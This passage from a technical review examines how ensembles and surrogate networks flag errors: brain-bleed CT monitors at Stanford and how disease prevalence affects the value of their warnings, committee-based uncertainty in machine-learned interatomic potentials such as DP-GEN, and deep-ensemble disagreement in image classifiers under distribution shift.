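The shared errors mostly involved extremely faint bleeds or features that resemble blood. Calcium deposits and tumours, for example, can look bright on a CT scan, as fresh blood does. To find out what makes the networks agree, the lab labelled the features of 281 studies by hand and applied Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. On scans with a bleed, the bleed's volume mattered most, and the networks agreed more on larger bleeds. On scans without one, lookalike features lowered agreement, and brain volume, the patient's age and the rotation of the image also affected it. The confidence level therefore seems to reflect largely how easy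 a scan is. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the networks disagree on moderately hard scans and agree again on those that mislead nearly all of them.

Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The published counts imply that the detector reported a bleed on 60 scans that had none and missed 532 of the 1,315 real bleeds, or 40%. All five monitors agreed with 21 of the false reports and 117 of the misses, so 9% of the bleeds in the test were missed by all six networks.

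### Separate thresholds for "bleed" and "no bleed"

The system turns the agreement level into one of three labels, which tell the radiologist to have increased, similar or decreased confidence in the detector. The thresholds depend on the detector's answer:

| Monitors that agree | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
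| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| None | Decreased | Decreased |

The lab set these thresholds with advice from radiologists, based on the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. The lab seems to have measured that accuracy on the same scans it used to report the results, which would make the results look somewhat better than they would on new scans.

A "no bleed" answer gets a warning only when all five monitors contradict it. If four monitors find a bleed and one does not, the label is still "similar confidence". This rule limits false alarms but leaves most errors without a warning. The published results imply that only about a fifth of all errors got the label "decreased confidence", including about 100 of the 532 missed bleeds and 19 of the 60 false reports. A warning on every scan without unanimous agreement would have covered 77% of the errors but interrupted the radiologist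 on 45% of scans.

### How prevalence changes the value of a warning

The lab resampled its studies to create test sets with prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, where prevalence is the share of scans that contain a bleed. It assumed that a radiologist who reviews a "decreased confidence" scan always finds the right answer, and it counted the review as a false alarm if the detector's answer was already correct.

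In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, David Larson, one of the lab's directors, told Carey that "accuracy" here essentially means the share of positive or negative answers that are correct. When the detector reported a bleed, the reviews improved this share by 4.7%, 11% and 38% at prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, respectively, with false alarms of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. When it reported no bleed, the gains were 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, with false alarms of 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%. By this comparison, false alarms for "no bleed" answers clearly outweighed the gain at 5% prevalence and were about equal to it at 15%.

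The two kinds of percentage have different bases, so this comparison can mislead. The gains are relative: 38% means that the share of correct "bleed" answers rose from about 46% to 63%. The false alarms appear to be a share of all scans. Converting both to numbers of scans makes them comparable:

| Per 10,000 scans (approximate) | 30% prevalence | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of a bleed corrected | 84 | 98 | 113 |
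| Correct reports of a bleed reviewed needlessly | 89 | 45 | 14 |
| Missed bleeds found | 229 | 115 | 37 |
| Correct "no bleed" answers reviewed needlessly | 110 | 130 | 140 |

As the prevalence of bleeds falls from 30% to 5%, the share of warnings that are right rises from about half to nine in ten when the detector reports a bleed, but falls from about two thirds to one fifth when it answers "no bleed".

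Bayes' rule explains the second pattern:

odds that a "no bleed" warning is right = odds of a bleed × (share of bleeds that get this warning / share of bleed-free scans that get it)

In the test, about 7.6% of scans with a bleed and 1.5% of scans without one got this warning, a ratio of about 5. At 30% prevalence, the odds of a bleed are 3 to 7 before the warning and about 15 to 7 after it, so about 68% of warnings are right. At 5% prevalence, about 21% are right, and at about 17% prevalence, half are. A hospital with lower prevalence can't raise the threshold, because the warning already requires all five monitors to disagree with the main model. It could switch these warnings off, add monitors, or use the monitors' probabilities instead of their votes.

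A warning that is usually wrong may still be worthwhile. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would review 177 "no bleed" scans to find 37 bleeds the detector missed, and a missed bleed can do far more harm than an unnecessary second look. But radiologists normally read these scans whatever the detector reports, and they would presumably find many of the bleeds without a warning. The study measures the improvement over the detector alone, not over a radiologist using the detector.

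Prevalence also affects how often a unanimous report of a bleed is wrong. In the original test mix, 3% of these reports were wrong. At 5% prevalence, there are 19 bleed-free scans for every scan with a bleed, so rare shared mistakes add up, and the same counts imply that about 34% of unanimous reports would be wrong. The system would still label them "increased confidence". This estimate is rough because it rests on only 21 shared false reports, but it suggests that the label also needs a threshold that depends on prevalence.

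The benefit for "no bleed" answers occurs at the 30% prevalence setting, which Stanford Medicine describes as typical of emergency departments but which is closer to what the lab found in its hospital's inpatients. In 8,935 studies from July to November 2024, the lab found a prevalence of 34.8% in inpatients, 9.1% in outpatients and 6.5% in emergency patients. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered 29,766 head scans, mostly from emergency departments, and a commercial detector reported a bleed on about 5% of them. Emergency departments may therefore be where "no bleed" warnings are least reliable, and a hospital would do well to measure its own prevalence before setting thresholds.

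### How many monitors, how large and how much data

The lab also varied the monitoring system and measured error detection in two ways that don't depend on a chosen threshold. One measure combines the share of errors that were flagged with the share of flagged answers that were wrong. The other combines the share of correct answers that weren't flagged with the share of unflagged answers that were correct.

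Adding monitors improved both measures. The first rose from one monitor to four and then roughly levelled off. The second was still improving at five, the most the lab tried, so these results don't show where the gains would stop.

More training data also helped, but the gains levelled off. The preprint reports that this happened at about 10,000 studies. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the published paper, gives a figure of about a quarter of the data, or roughly 4,600 studies. A large hospital system could collect either number, but every new disease would need its own labelled collection.

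Large networks trained on all the data generally performed best, and large networks trained on only 5% of the data performed worst. At 5% prevalence, however, small networks trained on just 918 studies did best. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks trained on all the data had adapted too closely to the training set's 41% prevalence. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training monitors at a lower prevalence. If they are right, the best monitor for an inpatient ward may be a poor choice for an outpatient clinic, even with the same detector.

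The lab repeated the main tests with an open-source detector that had come second in the 2019 contest and got similar results. It retrained this detector on half of the contest data and trained the monitors on the other half. The halves contained different scans from the same collection, so this was a mild test of training a detector and its monitors on different data.

### From stored scans to live use

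The system can run while a radiologist reads a scan, but the published study tested it on stored scans and describes no radiologists working with the confidence labels. Stanford Medicine writes that the system increased clinicians' confidence in more than half the cases, but that figure is the share of scans on which all five monitors agreed with the detector, not a measure of clinicians' confidence. Many devices in this field lack prospective testing. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those FDA-cleared devices to registered prospective trials.

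The calculated gains assume that radiologists correct every error they review, so how they respond to the labels matters. Marcus Schabacker, the head of the medical safety nonprofit ECRI, questioned such assumptions in a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Requiring a clinician to glance at an X-ray that AI has interpreted does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors. Fang and colleagues also warn that when all the monitors share the detector's error, the "increased confidence" label could give clinicians false confidence and lead to more misdiagnoses. A trial could measure whether radiologists miss more bleeds in such cases with the label than without it.

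The monitors may also work better for some patients than for others. In their 2026 brief, Fang and colleagues report that performance differed by gender, age and race. They attribute this to some groups being underrepresented in the training data or to differences between the training and test populations. They leave diseases other than brain bleeds to future work.

The lab also proposed tracking agreement over days, weeks or months to detect a decline in the detector's performance, for instance after a hospital buys new scanners. It did not test this idea, and its own counts suggest that agreement might not reveal a rise in errors. Suppose the share of scans with bleeds rises from 5% to 30%, while the detector and the monitors perform as they did in the test, both on scans with bleeds and on scans without. The detector's error rate would rise from 5.6% to 14.8%, because it misses bleeds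 much more often than it reports false ones, but the share of scans with unanimous agreement would only rise from 54% to 55%. Splitting the scans by the detector's answer would reveal a change, but it would be confusing, because unanimous agreement on reported bleeds would rise from 56% to 75% while the overall error rate grew.

Other groups have built monitors for gradual decline that do not use surrogates of this kind. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study at two hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service, followed two third-party AI products for chest X-rays. It monitored changes in the images and the products' outputs, as well as the agreement between the products and human readers. The outputs stayed stable for most findings, and most of the unusual images had fixable quality problems. Some batch tests train surrogates specifically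 to disagree, with the aim of detecting harmful shifts in hospital data.

Radiologists' reports can expose errors that every image network shares, but only once the reports are written. Flanders and colleagues had nine language models extract from the reports on their 29,766 scans whether each described a bleed, then used the models' combined answers to grade the commercial detector. However, 14% of the 1,726 reports that experts checked by hand were too ambiguous or incomplete to use, and the language models often mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull. The radiologists had also seen the detector's answer before they wrote their reports, so some of its errors may have passed into the labels. Flanders and colleagues consider checking the detector with several image models ideal but prohibitively costly.

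US regulators have asked how to monitor medical AI after its release but have not endorsed a particular method. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited evidence on methods already in clinical use, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, and stated that it was not guidance. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper that also covers monitoring after release, but only for generative AI devices, according to an FDA announcement (2026). ECRI has since received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Schabacker gave no timetable for it in November, Health Data Management reports.

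In their May 2026 brief, Fang and colleagues propose making real-time monitoring part of accreditation by the American College of Radiology. In December, the college launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI. According to *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026), the programme will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor their AI tools, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027.

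## Committees of learned force models in atomic simulation

A molecular dynamics simulation calculates how the atoms in a material move. At each step, it works out the force on every atom and moves the atoms a tiny distance. Accurate forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way to solve the quantum mechanics of the electrons. DFT is so slow that simulations using it typically cover only hundreds of atoms for about 100 picoseconds (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *DP-GEN*).

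A neural network trained on DFT results can predict similar forces with a small fraction of the computation. But the predicted forces also determine where the atoms move next, so one bad force can push them into an arrangement unlike any in the training data, where the next force may be worse. This is covariate shift, because the arrangements change while the correct force for a given arrangement stays the same, and the main model's own errors can cause it.

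The usual safeguard is a committee, or ensemble, of networks. One network drives the simulation as the main model, and the others serve as surrogates. In *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026) trace the use of committees in this field to 2012 work by Artrith and Behler and report that a committee typically has three to eight networks.

### The DP-GEN procedure

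The best-known version is DP-GEN, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation* and released as software a year later. It repeats five steps:

1. Train four networks on the same DFT data, changing only the random numbers that set their starting weights.
2. Let one network drive many short simulations at different temperatures and pressures, and save the arrangement of atoms every 0.02 picoseconds.
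3. Calculate the forces in each saved arrangement with all four networks, and compute the disagreement score.
4. Sort the arrangements with two thresholds.
5. Run DFT on a random selection from the middle group, add the results to the training data and retrain the networks.

The score, which Zhang and colleagues call the model deviation, is the largest standard deviation of the predicted force on any atom:

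ε = max over atoms i of √( [ |F₁ᵢ − F̄ᵢ|² + … + |F₄ᵢ − F̄ᵢ|² ] / 4 )

Here F₁ᵢ is the force that network 1 predicts on atom i, and F̄ᵢ is the mean of the four predictions. For copper, Zhang and colleagues used these thresholds, in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å):

| Score | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Accept | The networks probably have enough data here |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | Candidate for DFT | The networks need data here |
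| 0.20 or more | Discard | The arrangement is probably unphysical, for example with two atoms too close together |

Discarding the worst cases avoids wasted DFT calculations. Early networks are inaccurate and move atoms into positions that a real material would never reach, and a better network won't move them there. The rule is less suitable for simulating radiation damage, in which atoms do come very close together.

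Suppose an arrangement has 100 atoms. On 99 of them, the four networks predict forces of 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 eV/Å in the same direction, with a standard deviation of 0.014. On the last atom, which sits next to a gap in the crystal, they predict 0.38, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.085. The score is the largest standard deviation, 0.085, so the arrangement becomes a candidate for DFT. If the predictions for that atom were 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, the score would be 0.28 and the program would discard the arrangement.

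The average over all 100 atoms in the first case is only 0.015, which would have hidden the problem, so Zhang and colleagues chose the maximum. They also found forces more useful than energy, because energy is a total for the whole arrangement and a failure at one atom barely changes it.

The copper run took 48 rounds and covered temperatures from 50 kelvin to twice the melting point. It explored 25 million arrangements and sent 7,646 of them, or 0.03%, to DFT.

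### Buying the correct answer

Researchers can get the correct answer for a doubtful atomic arrangement the same day by running DFT. A false alarm requires one extra calculation, which still yields a training example. Researchers can also check the disagreement score against true errors, and retrain the models to cover arrangements unlike those in the original training data.

Chepkasov and colleagues surveyed more than seventy studies and report that choosing training data in these ways often cuts the number of DFT calculations tenfold for models of a single material. They add that the field has no standard way to show that these methods beat a well-chosen random sample. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) found that picking cases with high ensemble spread was barely better than picking at random for an aluminium surface,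 but helped more for liquid water.

However, DP-GEN runs DFT only on the middle group, where the four networks disagree moderately, so it never checks an arrangement that all four get wrong in the same way. Retraining then corrects the error only if a similar arrangement happens to fall in the middle group.

The networks are also only as accurate as DFT, because they learn its errors. Removing one atom from a copper crystal takes 1.29 eV in experiments, but DFT gives 1.02 eV and DP-GEN's networks give 0.99 eV, with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV. *Errors that matter* (2026) addresses this by training an ensemble on several versions of the quantum calculation and calibrating the ensemble's spread against experiments.

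The same copper results give an early sign that the spread can understate the error. For an extra atom at one kind of site in the crystal, the networks predict an energy of 3.472 eV, while DFT gives 3.616 eV. The error is only 4%, but it is 24 times the networks' standard deviation of 0.006 eV.

### How closely spread follows error

Even on familiar kinds of input, the spread can predict individual errors poorly. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested four AIMNet2 networks on 3.76 million molecules held out of training. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.229, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they labelled the half with the larger spread "unreliable", 57.6% of the labels were right, compared with 60% if they had called every molecule reliable.

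That comparison is slightly harsh, because the rule had to flag half the molecules when only 40% had large errors, and random guessing would have scored 50%. But a small classifier using the internal features of a single network reached 71.6%. It had to be trained on known errors, which are easy to get in this field.

Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023), in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, tested a larger shift. They trained 30 networks on liquid silicon, reasoning that atoms in a liquid take on so many local arrangements that the data should largely cover solids too. On other liquid samples, the spread of the networks' predictions and their error were both small and similar in size. On eight crystal forms, the error was up to about five times the spread. For a crystal with a missing atom, the error was around 1 eV, and the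 DFT value never fell within one standard deviation of the prediction.

The spread didn't separate good predictions from bad ones either. Two of the crystal forms had a similar spread of about 2 meV per atom. The networks described one accurately but got the other wrong, so they ranked the two in the wrong order of stability.

A threshold on committee spread can fail even when spread and error rise together. In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a committee on two very different kinds of tungsten structure: slightly strained crystals and tiny spheres with large free surfaces. The spheres were much harder to fit, which raised the threshold derived from the training data. All the test arrangements contained kinds of defect absent from training, but the committee flagged only 0.076% of them. Some of the rest had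 errors near 0.0001 eV/Å and needed no warning, but the threshold also missed sites with errors around 0.1 eV/Å.

### Why the spread can fall while the error grows

Each network's error has a part that all members share and a part of its own. The spread measures only the second part, while averaging the members removes much of the second part and none of the first. If the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the mean squared error, then for a large committee

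typical error of the average / spread = √( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

The error and the spread are equal when ρ is 0.5. Lu and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.85 between their networks' errors on liquid silicon. At that value of ρ, the error would be 2.4 times the spread. On some of the crystals, the error was five times the spread, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.96. Training the networks on different samples of the liquid data didn't lower the correlation, which was then 0.88.

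An experiment by Kahle and Zipoli shows that networks in a committee can share an error because they share an activation function, the rule by which each artificial neuron turns its input into an output. Kahle and Zipoli trained eight small networks on ten points from a known curve, the energy of two atoms at different distances. Beyond the last training point, all eight departed from the true curve in nearly the same way. At large distances, every network predicted too low an energy with the hyperbolic tangent, a common activation function, and too high an energy with another. In each case, the networks had different random starts but the same activation function. When the researchers mixed activation functions within each network, the predictions spread out more at large distances, though a shared bias remained at short ones.

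The clearest cases of a falling spread come from carbon. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, on diamond, graphite and graphene. On held-out samples, the spread and the error were similar in size on average. They then stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 20%. In all four kinds of ensemble, the spread at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. SchNet, a newer type of network, was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled off too. When diamond was stretched, the true energy rose, but the networks' predictions clustered around a nearly flat curve.

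One possible cause is saturation. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out near −1 and 1, so once most neurons reach those limits, further compression hardly changes any network's output. Differences between the networks then stop growing while the true energy keeps rising. Kurniawan and colleagues found saturated neurons in strongly compressed graphene, which fits this explanation, but they also found them in ordinary graphene, where the networks are accurate. Saturation is therefore at most a partial explanation. They also suggest that far from the training data, the networks may lack the information to produce meaningfully different outputs.

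Two-threshold sorting assumes that the score keeps rising as arrangements get stranger. If the spread falls instead, an arrangement bad enough to discard could score below 0.05 and pass. The spread usually rises first, so a simulation would probably trigger a warning before reaching such an arrangement. It is therefore safer to distrust everything after a warning than to judge each saved arrangement separately.

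### Committees of large pretrained models

Recent force models cover most of the periodic table, and some have a billion or more parameters, so training several copies takes too much compute. Beck and Simko (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, instead attach several output modules to one pretrained model and train only those modules. This takes little compute, but all the modules use the same description of the atoms, so they will share any error that comes from it.

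*Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines eleven models of different designs that other groups had already trained, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On a test set of over a million atomic arrangements, the rank correlation between the spread of the models' predictions and the force error was 0.87. On three other groups of materials, it was between 0.82 and 0.92. For one tungsten alloy, dropping the 5% of arrangements with the largest spread cut the typical force error from 10 eV/Å to below 0.1 eV/Å. Spread and error were less closely related for pure carbon.

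Variety in design probably explains only part of the gap between 0.87 and Mehdi and colleagues' 0.229. Liu and colleagues scored forces rather than energies, and their spreads ranged over nearly five orders of magnitude. Ranking a tiny error below a huge one is much easier than ranking similar errors correctly.

Models with different designs can still share a bias from their data. Persson and Ceder (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, describe three pretrained models that all underestimate how sharply the energy curves as atoms move. They trace this to training data that consist mostly of atoms near their resting positions. A crystal is stable against a small movement of its atoms if the energy curves upwards, so a model that underestimates the curvature could predict an instability that doesn't exist.

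*Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) found such false instabilities when comparing three pretrained models with DFT. DFT confirmed all 15 unanimous predictions of upward curvature but only 5 of the 14 unanimous predictions of downward curvature. The samples are small, but the reliability of unanimous predictions depended on the answer, as it did with the brain-bleed monitors. Persson and Ceder report that a single extra DFT calculation can largely correct the softening. But if all the members of a committee share the softening, their agreement gives little reason to run that calculation.

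### Rescaling the spread

If the error is usually about three times the spread, an obvious remedy is to multiply the spread by three. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) gives the standard formula for the factor α, fitted on held-out data with known answers:

α² = average of (error² / spread²)

In a small committee, the members sometimes land close together by luck, and dividing by that tiny spread inflates the average. For M members, the corrected formula is

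α² = −1/M + (M − 3)/(M − 1) × average of (error² / spread²)

The correction requires at least four members and can be large. For a committee of four with an average of 16, the simple formula gives a factor of 4, but the corrected one gives 2.3.

The same factor can also multiply each member's deviation from the committee mean. *Accurate Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Polyacene Molecular Crystals* (2025) fitted a factor of 2.8 for forces on 2,100 structures of naphthalene. Applied to the earlier forces of 0.38, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.62, it would give 0.16, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.84. The rescaled predictions can then be used to calculate other quantities, such as vibration frequencies, with error estimates.

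Multiplying every spread by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help identify the worst predictions. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) lets the correction vary with each atom's surroundings and reports a much stronger link between uncertainty and error for a large pretrained model.

No single factor works everywhere. Kahle and Zipoli tested committees of eight on arrangements outside their training data and looked for a multiple of the spread that would cover the errors:

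| System | Covers 90% of force errors | Covers all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | No factor does |
| Benzene molecule | 1.4 | 8.2 |

The benzene committee used a different type of network, so the material may not explain the whole difference. For water, no scaling factor could make the spread cover the error everywhere, because the spread was zero in some places where the error was not.

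A scaling factor fitted in-distribution can fail after a shift because it assumes a fixed balance between shared and individual error. If ρ is 0.85 on the held-out data, the right factor is 2.4. If a shift raises ρ to 0.96, the right factor is 4.9, and the rescaled spread is half as large as it should be. In a worse case, Lu and colleagues followed atoms settling around a gap in a silicon crystal, and the spread changed more than twofold while the error stayed near 1 eV. Along some other paths, the spread fell as the error rose, which no constant factor can correct.

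Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the factor on data closer to those in use. *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* (2020) describes taking arrangements from short simulations driven by the committee and recalculating them with the reference method. But a short run may miss a rare event, such as the formation of a defect that starts a phase change. Researchers could also recalculate a few randomly chosen arrangements from throughout the long run, including ones that the committee accepted. This would expose some errors that all the members share. If the simulation is too large for DFT, they would first have to cut out a small piece around the atoms of interest.

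## Image classifiers trained from different random starts

The committees that drive atomic simulations mostly contain copies of one network that differ only in their random starting weights. Image classifiers use the same design under the name "deep ensemble". A deep ensemble can give a warning when its members' averaged prediction is uncertain or when the members disagree. The averaged prediction has held up fairly well under distribution shift, but disagreement has done worse than the usual explanation of ensembles predicts. Neither gives a warning when all the members make the same confident error.

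### Building a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave a recipe that requires little change to ordinary training:

1. Choose a training loss that is lowest on average when the network outputs the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers already has this property.
2. Train several copies of the network, five by default, on the whole training set. Give each copy different random starting weights and a different random order of examples.
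3. Average the members' probabilities to get the prediction.

Giving each member its own random sample of the training data, an older way to make members differ, made the results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Averaging the networks' predictions improved accuracy. On ImageNet, the top prediction was wrong on 22.2% of images with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, so every answer was wrong. Its averaged predictions became more uncertain as they added members. But the disagreement score was lowest for the letter "I", which looks like a 1, even though it isn't a digit.

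### Calibration on corrupted images

The best-known evidence for deep ensembles under shift comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, to test images at five strengths each. They then measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A value of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

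The table compares a single network, the same network with its confidence rescaled using familiar data, and an ensemble of ten networks. The upper quartile is the calibration error that a quarter of the shifted test sets exceeded.

| Calibration error (lower is better) | Single network | Rescaled | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
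| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Advertising clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertising clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, the ensemble was clearly the best of the three methods. Rescaling worked well on familiar data but lost much of its benefit as the corruption grew, as did the scaling factors for force models. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five members. On the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by randomly replacing some input values, the ensemble was no better calibrated than one network, although it ranked likely clicks better at most levels of shift.

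Every method also got worse as the shift increased. One test mixed bacterial DNA sequences from ten familiar classes with sequences from 60 unfamiliar ones. The ensemble did best, but even its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

These figures describe the averaged probabilities, not the disagreement score, but disagreement affects them. Suppose four members give "husky" 95%, and the fifth gives "husky" 1% and "wolf" 95%. The fifth member lowers the average for "husky" from 95% to 76%.

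### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one, so its advantage could come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in a single network. The wider network was no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, which suggested that size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

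Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy and reached a different conclusion. They used 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted images, and ensembles followed the same trend. Ensembles were also no better calibrated on shifted images than single networks with equal calibration on familiar ones. Ensembles that mixed architectures had no extra robustness either.

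The two results are compatible. Ovadia and colleagues' wider network was no more accurate than the original under strong corruption, so it was not the kind of single-network match for an ensemble that Abe and colleagues describe. An ensemble reliably improves on its own members, but a sufficiently good single network can have the same advantages. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network isn't always straightforward to train, so an ensemble may still be easier.

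In the same study, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one larger network had nearly the same average error in their probabilities. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their per-image gains of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a shifted set. Ensemble members therefore tend to disagree on images that a larger network would handle better. Their disagreement helps find errors that more capacity could fix, but it doesn't reveal errors that the larger network would repeat.

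Deep ensembles are still a standard recommendation. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates them high for both calibration and out-of-distribution detection, citing Ovadia and colleagues. Those 2019 results support the calibration rating for images, but Abe and colleagues' comparison makes them weak evidence that disagreement between the models causes the good calibration.

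### Why members should diverge, and by how much

The usual argument for disagreement as a warning is that training data force the members to agree on familiar inputs and leave them free to differ elsewhere. A model with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and x₂ is zero in every training example. Training adjusts w₁ but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the training error. Each member therefore keeps its random starting value of w₂. If a new input has x₂ = 3, the members' predictions differ by three times the differences between those starting values. The spread is zero on the training data and grows with distance from them, as the argument says.

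The size of the spread, however, depends on the scale of the starting weights, which is an arbitrary choice. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. Making the starting weights ten times larger makes the spread ten times larger, although the models have learned the same thing. In both cases, the true effect of x₂ might be very large or zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves the general version of this result for linear models and argues that disagreement in real ensembles also reflects training settings rather than missing knowledge. Engineers therefore need to check a disagreement threshold against actual errors, and a change in the training settings can make an old threshold useless.

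*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) likewise distinguishes the variance among very large models from established measures of uncertainty. Size can also reduce disagreement for a statistical reason. If each ensemble member is an average of many independent models, the averages vary less as the number of models grows. With 100 models in each average, the spread is a tenth of the spread with one. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows this effect in forests of decision trees and suggests that large networks may behave like such averages internally. If so, larger members could agree more on unfamiliar inputs even where they are still wrong.

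### Mutual information as a detector of unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the argument on full-sized photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet categories, changing only the random seed, and tried to separate familiar images from nine out-of-distribution sets, including plants and animals from iNaturalist, medical images and random noise. None of these sets contained any of the 200 categories, so every prediction on them was wrong. This task differs from covariate shift, where a correct category still exists.

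The scores they compared included mutual information, which measures only disagreement, and average entropy, which measures only how unsure the members are individually. Their sum is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The paper reports a false positive rate at a fixed 95% threshold. By the usual convention, the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass, and the false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass:

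| Unfamiliar images accepted | iNaturalist | Openimage-O | Categories similar to the 200 | Mean of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 59% | 71% | 82% | 62% |
| Average entropy of five | 52% | 67% | 80% | 57% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 57% | 68% | 81% | 58% |
| Mutual information | 90% | 78% | 84% | 79% |

Mutual information, which keeps only the disagreement among the five networks, was barely better at this threshold on iNaturalist than a score that ignored the image. Such a score would accept 95% of the unfamiliar images. Over all thresholds, mutual information did better, with an AUROC of 0.82 for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but a single network's entropy reached 0.90.

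Mutual information did poorly because it can be low even when every member is uncertain. Suppose that for a familiar but difficult picture, one member gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and another gives the reverse. Their average entropy is 0.72 bits and their mutual information is 0.28 bits. For a strange picture, the first member gives four categories 15% each and four others 10% each, and the second does the opposite. Their average entropy rises to 2.97 bits, but their mutual information falls to 0.03 bits.

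| | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar picture, members split between cat and dog | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Strange picture, members unsure among eight categories | 2.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

Average entropy is correctly higher for the strange picture, while mutual information is wrongly higher for the other one. Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in their data. On most of the unfamiliar sets, the individual networks' predictions were already uncertain, so average entropy was high and the networks had little room to disagree.

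The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. The dataset contains unfamiliar images selected because a trained ResNet was confident on them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each of their own networks was also confident on such images, which allowed the networks to disagree strongly. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for detecting confident errors that differ between members. On other images, the members' own uncertainty is usually the better warning.

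Abe and colleagues had found something similar with milder shifts that kept the same categories. Members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images for which the members' predictions were equally uncertain. Measuring disagreement therefore added little to measuring that uncertainty.

Although disagreement contributes little, ensembles still detect unfamiliar images better than single networks do. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to averaging, which cancels some of the mistakes that each network makes as a detector. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows how much those detectors can vary. With one detection method, five networks that differed only in their random seed accepted between 46.6% and 84.7% of unfamiliar images as familiar. Networks that perform similarly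 on familiar data can therefore behave very differently on unfamiliar data, so testing only one may give a misleading result.

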